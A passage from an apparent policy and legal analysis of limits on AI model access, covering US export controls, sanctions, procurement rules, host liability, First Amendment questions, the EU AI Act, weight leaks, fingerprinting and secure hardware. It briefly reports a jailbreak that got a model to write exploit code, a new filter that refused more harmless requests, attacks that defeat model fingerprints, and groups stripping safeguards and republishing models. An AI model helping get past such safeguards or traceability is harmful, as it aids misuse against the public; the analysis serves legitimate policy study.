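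The problem was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic disputed this. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its staff repeated the exercise and every model they tried could write the same demonstration. They included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose Kimi models are open-weight. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, the order removed a monitored service and left foreign hackers with a downloadable model that could do the same thing.

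The order formally restricted access, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, so it could not identify the foreigners inside the United States whom the order covered. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the definition of a foreign national excluded lawful permanent residents. A French engineer with a green card could use Fable 5, while her French colleague on a work visa could not.

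On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which the company could do by checking a list. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again.

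The order's legal basis was doubtful. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends questions and gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as releasing the model. Commerce decided in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein observes that the bill would hardly be necessary if the law already covered remote use.

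Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though people can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some individual answers are controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build software for cyberattacks. But Commerce named the models in its letter, not particular answers.

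A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls. The law is clearer about the weights themselves. According to Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, handing them over would count as releasing technology. So existing law gives the strongest basis for restrictions when a developer sends an unpublished file to a selected foreigner, and a weaker basis for hosted access and for files that anyone can download.

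### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List is Commerce's list of foreign companies and institutions to which nobody may send American technology without a licence. A listing restricts what goes to the company, such as chips and software, and an American who downloads a file from Hugging Face sends the company nothing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, but overstates a listing's effect by describing it as effectively blocking Americans' access to the laboratories' technology.

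Z.ai has been on the US Entity List, under the name Zhipu, since January 2025, and it published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House Select Committee on China, mentions the listing and warns that the model's weights are available to everyone. A listing therefore doesn't ban a company from releasing a model or ban people from using it. It makes the company's next model harder to train, and may deter cautious American companies from using the current one.

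Sanctions come closer to a use ban. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the Treasury can freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. If it did this to Moonshot, Americans could not pay for Moonshot's hosted service or sign a commercial licence, which some Chinese developers now require from their largest users. It is less clear whether sanctions would stop a startup from using free weights under a standard licence, because the 1977 law does not let the president restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Courts relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they stopped President Trump from banning TikTok. If weights are informational materials, sanctions would block paid dealings with Moonshot but not the use of its free weights.

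The same law also lets the government restrict foreign information technology that enters the country. In 2024 Commerce used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, though people who kept using their copies faced no penalty. A similar order could require American hosts to stop offering a Chinese model, but the limit on informational materials could block that order too.

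The reason for a sanction also affects whom it protects. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models. But copying is a poor guide to whether a developer's model is dangerous. Sanctions for distillation could apply to the developer of a harmless translation model distilled from Claude, but not to the developer of an excellent hacking model trained independently.

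### Procurement rules

A procurement rule limits what government offices may buy and use. It binds those offices and the companies that sell to them, so it is a use ban for one sector. Texas, New York and Virginia made such rules in early 2025 by barring DeepSeek from state government devices.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two federal proposals that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October 2026, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It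 would also cover models derived from these by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

The clause on derivatives closes a loophole but is hard to enforce. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a contractor might use such a product without knowing where its model came from. Even the government loses track of which models it uses. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

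These rules protect government systems from tampered models but will rarely stop criminals. They can also affect private customers. A software company that sells one product to both the army and supermarkets may remove the Chinese model for everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more.

### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers. A rule on those providers would affect Airbnb without anyone having to inspect its computers.

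A law could make hosts liable for hosting Chinese models, an idea that had entered the debate by July, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. The host would have to pay when something goes wrong, but the law would not directly forbid anything. Whether this works as a ban or as a limit on users depends on the details.

Liability law can work as a ban on hosting a model or as a limit on who can use it, depending on whether it protects hosts that take precautions. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from a model and estimates a 1% chance each year that a customer will use it for an attack that costs the host $500 million in damages. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the host drops the model and all its customers lose access. If the law instead protects hosts that verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious requests, and this costs $1 million a year, the host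 keeps the model, earns $1 million a year, and turns away people who won't identify themselves.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. But if a host's liability depended on the developer's nationality, the host could avoid liability by replacing Kimi with an equally capable American model, with little effect on a criminal customer.

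Know-your-customer rules require the checks directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. To comply, a data centre has to find out who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as a control on how customers use the chips.

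The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent machines to train models on, but it doesn't stop an American host from running Qwen for an American customer. A know-your-customer duty for open-weight models would have to cover domestic customers too. It would also need a threshold, because checking somebody who rents a thousand chips for a month is simple enough, but checking everyone who sends a few questions to a small model would be very expensive and catch very little.

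### The dispute over Chinese models since July

The House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026, but the dispute became prominent in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower price. Officials discussed the Entity List, sanctions, procurement limits and security warnings, but very little of this has become law. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

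| Measure | When | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity listing of more Chinese laboratories, over distillation | Considered from July | No action by mid-October |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July | Not imposed by 20 November |
| Liability for American hosts | Discussed in July | No rule adopted |
| Joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | September | Issued, but binds nobody |
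| China FIREWALL Act | 1 October | Introduced, not law by mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | October | Not law by mid-October |
| Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | 19 November | In force, but aimed at computing power |
| Compulsory disclosure by American users | November | Under discussion |

The disclosure idea would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials saw it as a way to discourage the use of these models without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to the same article.

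The committees published their findings on the same day, 20 November. They compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies had bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The committees argued that a model may be harder to remove, because someone can download it, rename it and build it into other products. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report cautions American companies against using Chinese models. Its recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies.

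### Would barring businesses stop misuse?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against a ban in a post that Anthropic published in late July. His two main fears are that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and that somebody will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Restricting what American companies download would not prevent the first, because such a government could train its model in secret and give it only to its army. He thinks open weights may well increase the second danger, but that barring American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

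Amodei is right about misuse. An attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in September and October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House committees cite this as an early warning, but a rule against using DeepSeek in American offices would not have stopped it. But the committees have other worries, including dependence on Chinese suppliers and hidden behaviour in the models. A ban on business use could reduce both risks, and his argument doesn't rule that out.

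Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a ban on cheap competitors. Amodei acknowledged this but said he had never aimed to protect the company from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the company had declined to sign the industry letter and that critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, instead of a ban.

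MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also thinks that banning open models as a class is a terrible idea. But he argues that safety reviews have no force unless the government can ban the models that fail them, so it needs some way to restrict weights. People who want a dangerous model must get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would not want it. He compares this with gun laws, which he says have made the public safer in many countries even though some criminals keep their guns.

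The comparison is weak in one respect, because a file is much easier to copy than a gun. MacCarthy's other example, copyright infringement, is closer but less encouraging, because piracy has survived decades of enforcement. His point about servers is stronger, because a large model needs expensive machines, and an attacker who can't rent them from a company that obeys the ban must buy them or find a host beyond American law. MacCarthy admits that offshore hosts are a problem and proposes cooperation with China, using access to the American market as leverage. His ban wouldn't cover a small model that runs on a laptop.

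Amodei's argument is against stopping legitimate companies from using a model for their own work, so it doesn't rule out MacCarthy's proposal. Some of a host's customers may be criminals, and barring the host from running a model that failed testing would stop them from using it there. Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that independent tests find unacceptably dangerous. In his July post, he doesn't explain how that power would apply to a Chinese model whose weights are already online, though he does say that testing would have to be global to work.

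### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are particularly suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. If model weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to release them would be one of these. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way.

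The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. Because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed, the government only had to show that the restriction served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

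It is harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is. People write source code partly for other people to read. Weights are produced by a training process, and nobody can read 405 billion numbers as an argument. But scientists study weights to learn how models work, and a developer who publishes them is sharing a research result. A court that followed *Corley* might accept a rule against weights that performed dangerously in tests. A rule against all Chinese weights would be harder to defend, because it would cover thousands of harmless models.

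A Chinese developer abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. A rule that made Americans register with the government before downloading Qwen would look rather similar. The government would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and a model running on an American company's own server need not send data to China.

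The usual model for a licensing scheme is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, the board itself had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Later decisions also require definite standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

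A statute covering weights might list the test results that disqualify a model, set the regulator a 30-day deadline, and let the developer see the evidence and challenge it before a judge. The June order to Anthropic had almost none of these features. It took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. The company supports a power to block unsafe releases but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

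One of the *Freedman* protections is harder to give for weights than for films. The state can still stop later screenings of a film that a judge wrongly allowed, but a higher court can't get weights back once a developer has published them. The government would therefore ask judges to keep the weights offline until every appeal had finished, and a developer with a harmless model might wait for years.

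### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models qualify as open source are exempt from the first two duties.

The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is above that threshold, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, took roughly a tenth as many operations and is below it. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against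 theft, though this last duty makes little sense for a file that anyone may download.

None of this requires a developer to ask permission before publishing a model or to check who downloads it. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission can therefore ban a release, but only if it already knows about the model. A recall of open weights would remove only the official copy. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing rules are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

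### The instruments compared

The table classifies each instrument by its effect on people who want to use an open-weight model, except in the row on hosted models.

| Instrument | Who has to obey | What it forbids | How it works | Status in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Developers | Releasing a model that fails | Release ban, or restricted access if partners may still have the model | Voluntary, and apparently not for open weights |
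| Export controls on weights | Whoever sends the file abroad or to a foreigner | Sending it without a licence | Restricted access; a release ban if published files lost their exemption | 2025 rule withdrawn |
| Export controls on hosted models | Developers who run models for customers | Serving foreigners without a licence | Restricted access on paper, a shutdown for everyone in June 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
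| Entity List | Suppliers of the listed company | Sending it American technology without a licence | Neither a ban nor a limit on users; hinders training | Zhipu listed, and still publishing |
| Sanctions | Americans | Dealing with the developer | Use ban, possibly not for free weights | Threatened |
| Procurement rules | Government offices and their suppliers | Buying or using named models | Use ban in one sector | Some state rules; wider federal bills pending |
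| Liability for hosts | Hosting companies | Nothing directly | Ban on hosting, or restricted access if checks protect the host | Discussed |
| Know-your-customer duties | Hosts and cloud providers | Serving customers they have not verified | Restricted access | In force only for large-scale computing for Chinese and other embargoed companies |

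## Do the limits hold once some people have the files?

When a developer gives a model's weights to approved people, the restriction works only while all of them keep the file private. If one of them posts it online, people without approval can download it, even if the other recipients follow the rules.

### Why one leak is enough

A copied model works exactly like the original, and copying it costs almost nothing. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta shared with researchers in 2023, had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in under twenty minutes. Leakers often use BitTorrent, a protocol in which people downloading a file also send each other pieces of it, so there is no central server to shut down.

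Takedown requests may work better against large models, which more often run in commercial data centres, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

Suppose each of *n* recipients has a probability *p* of leaking the file within a year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance is about 9.5% with 20 recipients and 99.3% with 1,000. The table gives the chance of a leak over other periods, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time.

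| Recipients | Two weeks | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

To share a model with 1,000 recipients for a year and keep the risk under 10%, a developer would need to get *p* down to about 0.01%, almost fifty times lower.

Real recipients are not independent, though. If a thousand laboratories store the weights with the same cloud company, one break-in can expose all their copies. For a given average *p*, the chance of at least one leak is then lower than the formula gives, because many of the leaks would happen together. If the cloud company is the only weak point, that chance is 0.5% however many laboratories there are.

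Two other complications make a leak more likely. A developer will probably approve the people it knows best first, so *p* rises as the list grows. The risk is also probably higher early on, because demand for a leaked copy is greatest when a model is new and few people have it, so the two-week figures are probably too low. The value of *p* is a guess, since developers rarely publish how many people they approved.

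### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, approving them case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta stood by its approach. It also filed copyright takedown requests, as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, and at least one copy went offline.

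It is unclear how many people had permission. In a letter on 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, and called the leak predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access, though that isn't the number it granted. VentureBeat reported in June that Meta was planning a version for commercial use, and in July the company published Llama 2, which most businesses could also use.

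The French company Mistral made a model for a much smaller group, "a few selected customers". On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, where it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mensch wrote that its initial training had finished on the day Mistral released its Mistral 7B model, 27 September 2023. The file therefore stayed private for four months at most.

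Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the file. In the replies, one user asked him to release the whole model "now that the cat is out of the bag".

Under the formula, the LLaMA leak was to be expected because many people had received the files. Miqu is more worrying because it leaked even though few people had them. But both cases are famous because the limits failed, and limits that hold don't make the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often leaks happen.

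### Two incidents from 2026

The closest cases from 2026 didn't involve leaked weights. In April Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, a hosted model unusually good at finding security flaws. A few members of a private Discord chat reportedly got into it on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used what it knew of the company's past practices to guess where the model was, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

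David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. So in the formula, *n* should be the number of people who can copy the file or lend out their access. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with 40 recipients, and a leak is practically certain with 2,000. Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could close the route the group had used, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

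The other incident was a theft. In September 2026 somebody offered Mistral's code for sale. According to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026), the company denied a new breach, and the code looked much like material that had leaked in May. A thief who can get into a developer's systems to steal code may also be able to reach its weights.

### Copies that avoid the gate without a leak

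Limits on access sometimes fail without anyone breaking the terms they agreed to. Meta requires people to fill in a form before downloading Llama 3.1 from its Hugging Face page, but its licence lets users redistribute the model as long as they pass on the terms. Other organisations, including the software company Unsloth, have posted copies on the same site without the form, and someone Meta would reject can download one of those. A form can only keep such people out if the licence forbids redistribution, as AlphaFold 3's does outside the user's own organisation.

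Licence terms also tend to disappear as people modify models and upload the results. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face. It traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses, including versions made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing earlier ones. The share that still displayed such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps of adaptation, so about an eighth would still display them after four steps. At seven steps, only 9% of the models had enough public information to judge which restrictions applied.

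A missing notice doesn't cancel the original licence, and most of these uploaders were probably careless rather than malicious. But later users may never learn about the restriction. Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies. A rule that copies a model's licence to the models derived from it had to be enforced almost perfectly to help much, because many parent models have no licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked with only moderate enforcement.

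Even a user who knows the terms can ignore them. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Reuters reported on it that November. Meta, whose terms forbade military use, called the use unauthorised but dismissed the importance of a single outdated model. A few days later it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Özcan and colleagues conclude from this that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

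Developers have seldom tested those terms in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports no known case of a model creator suing to enforce responsible-use terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse. Such a case would be hard to win. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), it is unclear whether copyright covers models at all, and some lawyers argue that a developer can't sue people who got the model from one of its licensees. The same paper predicts that private companies will comply with the terms anyway.

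### Fewer recipients and stronger contracts

The simplest way to make a leak less likely is to approve fewer laboratories. Cutting the list from 1,000 to 20 reduces the chance of a leak within a year from 99.3% to 9.5% if *p* stays the same, and *p* would probably fall too, because the developer can check 20 laboratories much more carefully. But the other 980 laboratories would then go without the model.

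A contract can give each recipient a reason to be careful. If a laboratory would owe $5 million for a leak, and the developer has a 20% chance of tracing a leak to it, the expected penalty for a leak is $1 million. The laboratory then has reason to spend a fair amount on locked-down computers and access logs. But American courts will enforce a sum agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the loss is hard to estimate when a leaked model might help a stranger commit a crime.

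Penalties work best on institutions. Miqu leaked through one customer's employee, and an employee may not care much if a leak harms the employer. The customer's contract also doesn't bind strangers who download the leaked copy.

Özcan and colleagues suggest following the example of biomedical databases such as dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with credentialed researchers and hold them to security standards. They also suggest sandboxes where researchers can experiment with a model without getting the raw weights. Similarly, UK Biobank now has most researchers analyse its data on its own cloud platform instead of downloading it.

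### Can a fingerprint identify the leaker?

The 20% in that example depends on whether the developer can work out whose copy leaked. It can try by putting a different fingerprint in each copy, often a secret question to which the model gives an unusual answer. When a model that may be a leaked copy appears, the developer asks it the secret questions and compares the answers with its records.

Suppose a developer writes 30 such questions. For each of 1,000 laboratories, it tosses a coin once per question to decide whether that laboratory's copy will answer in the unusual way. If a copy leaks with its fingerprint intact, the chance that any of the other 999 copies has the same pattern is about one in a million.

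Two dishonest laboratories could compare their copies to find differences. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving some of the same fingerprints to several recipients, so that the colluders' copies agree on part of the pattern. The paper proves that the developer can still identify a colluder if there are enough fingerprints, and that the number needed grows only slowly with the number of copies.

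Researchers have also tried to discourage collusion in other kinds of model. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes copies of an image generator that stop working when somebody combines them. *BlackCATT* (2026) finds that, in models several organisations train together, colluders cannot reliably estimate their risk of detection. That uncertainty may deter them even if the tracing is imperfect.

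Fingerprints usually survive ordinary changes to a model. Those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) still worked after quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory), and most of the models kept them after fine-tuning on two unrelated sets of examples. *FPEdit* (2025) also reports nearly perfect results after quantisation, but treats merging with an unmarked model as a harder test because merging dilutes the marked weights.

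A leaker who wants to stay anonymous is much harder to trace. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that was deliberately trying to avoid identification, and nearly all of them failed. In those tests the developer could only send questions to the suspicious model. If the leaker posts the file, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu, the developer can also examine the weights for more evidence.

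Mensch said that the leaked Mistral copy had a watermark, though he didn't say whether that was how the company found the customer. Tse and colleagues conclude that people can defeat such marks with some effort, but that the marks make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards. Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the copy, so if hackers stole it from a careful laboratory, the evidence will point to the laboratory. A fingerprint is therefore mainly useful for lowering *p* beforehand, among recipients who have a reputation to lose.

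### Running the weights inside secure hardware

A developer could also encrypt the weights as Tse and colleagues describe, so that recipients could run the model but not read the file. The model would run on a chip with a protected area that the chip's owner can't look into. Before sending the decryption key, the developer's server would check that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The chip would then decrypt the weights inside the protected area and give the user only the model's answers. Anyone who copied the 130-gigabyte file couldn't use it without a key, and the developer could stop issuing keys to a recipient who broke the rules.

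Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips already have protected areas of this kind, but no one has yet demonstrated the full scheme on a frontier model. The recipient also keeps the machine in its own building, which makes physical attacks possible. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

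If the hardware worked, it would remove some of the reasons for wanting the weights. A hospital could still keep patient records in the building, but a scientist who studies how models work by examining their weights would be locked out unless the approved software included the right tools. A model that runs only while the developer supplies keys is closer to a hosted model than to an open-weight one.

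### When is a delay worth having?

Supporters of access limits can accept that most will eventually fail, because a limit that fails after six months still gives people six months to prepare. This is a good argument if people use the time to fix the weakness that attackers would exploit.

Temporary limits help most with software, because defenders can use a model to fix flaws before attackers get it. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. An attacker who got the same model afterwards would not find those flaws in an updated copy of Firefox. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the flaws Z.ai listed when it announced GLM-5.3 included some in parts of the Linux kernel.

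Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with early access fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week.

| Time before attackers get the model | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 2 weeks | 810 |
| 12 weeks | 282 |
| 26 weeks | 65 |
| 52 weeks | 4 |

In this example, a two-week delay achieves little, and the second half of the year adds much less than the first. Restricting access therefore provides most of its benefit even if the files leak after six months. These figures apply only if users install the fixes. Firefox updates itself, but a hospital may run the same scanner software for ten years.

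Other dangers leave less to fix during the delay. If a model is good at writing fraudulent messages, restricting access for six months postpones the fraud by six months, which is worth something but has no further benefit. A model that helps design viruses is somewhere in between. Companies that make DNA to order could use the time to improve their checks on customers, but six months is unlikely to be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a virus that nobody has identified.

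The delay also helps only if the people who repair software have the model during it. AlphaFold 3's access rules admitted academics and excluded companies, and similar rules would work poorly for repairing commercial software. The delay stops being useful once attackers have a comparable model, which they may get from a developer abroad.

A developer should therefore decide in advance what a gate is for and when it will end. Z.ai decided in advance when the gate on GLM-5.3 would end, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its "temporary guardrails" with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The files are also less likely to leak during a short gate. In the leak table, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients is 18% over two weeks and 99.3% over a year.

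The plan should also cover an early leak. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the LLaMA leak had left Meta "in the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. Once a file is on BitTorrent, restricting access mostly shuts out people who obey the rules, so the developer might as well give the weights to every defender who can use them. If a single thief has the file and hasn't shared it, the restrictions still keep out everyone else. The developer may not know which has happened, or that there was a leak at all, so defenders may be working to a deadline that has already passed.

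### How a release ban compares

Under a release ban, no approved outsiders have the weights, but the developer's staff could still leak them and hackers could still steal them. Suppose the chance of either is 10% a year, and that this is the whole risk under a ban. If the developer also shares the weights with 20 outside laboratories, each with an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them that year, the chance that the weights escape rises to about 19%. With 1,000 laboratories, it is 99.4%.

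A ban is also easier to enforce. Every copy outside the company is illicit, so Hugging Face can delete any copy it finds without asking who uploaded it, and investigators can start with one company's access logs. With gated access, investigators might have to search a thousand laboratories, and a host that finds the model on a customer's server has to work out whether the customer is approved.

But if the weights do leak, the ban can't get them back either. It may leave people less prepared, because no outside defender has had the weights and fewer people will have looked for the flaws the model can find. The developer can reduce this problem by offering defenders a hosted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and someone who steals a password to a hosted model doesn't get a permanent copy of it.

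## Which misuse would a limit on users prevent?

Even if the weights never leaked, a limit on users would prevent misuse only by people who fail the check, could have run the model, and have no equally useful alternative. Many dangerous people aren't in that group. An intelligence service can probably get past the check, an amateur may be unable to run a model that needs eight expensive chips, and a fraudster can already download plenty of models that write convincing emails.

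### Four kinds of misuser

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four types:

- Ordinary users run a model as they find it, and rely on tricks that other people have published to get past its refusals.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with free tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it that carries out long tasks.
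- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. In practice, most of them will be states.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of rule would do to each type.

| Type | Gate with an identity check | Use ban in one country | Release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Stops them until somebody republishes the model | Stops those who rely on a host in that country, misses the rest | Stops them until the model leaks or a rival publishes an equal |
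| Skilled developers | Stops most, but admits some with a suitable employer | Misses them | Stops them, with the same exceptions |
| Professional teams | Delays them while they find a false identity or a dishonest insider | Misses them | Delays them while they steal the model or switch to another |
| Well-resourced actors | Barely delays them | Misses them | Delays them while they steal the model or train their own |

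The use ban prevents the least misuse because attackers rarely obey it, as Amodei argued about barring businesses. The gate and the release ban treat most outsiders much the same. The main difference is that the gate lets in dishonest people with good credentials.

Letting in even one member of a professional team matters a great deal because, as Tse and colleagues warn, such a team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Suppose 200 dangerous people want a model, 160 of them ordinary users, and a limit keeps out all but two. If one of those two belongs to a professional team that republishes the model, all 160 ordinary users can get a version with fewer safeguards than the original, so a limit that stops 99% of dangerous applicants may stop almost none of them for long.

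Not every capable group would republish a model, though. A gang that sells access to a hacking tool would lose customers by giving the tool away, and an intelligence service would rather keep a good tool secret. Hobbyists who dislike refusals are more likely to republish, and many have already posted versions of open-weight models that don't refuse on Hugging Face. An identity check should deter these hobbyists fairly well, since they don't intend serious crimes and wouldn't want a lawsuit.

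### Why "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" are too vague

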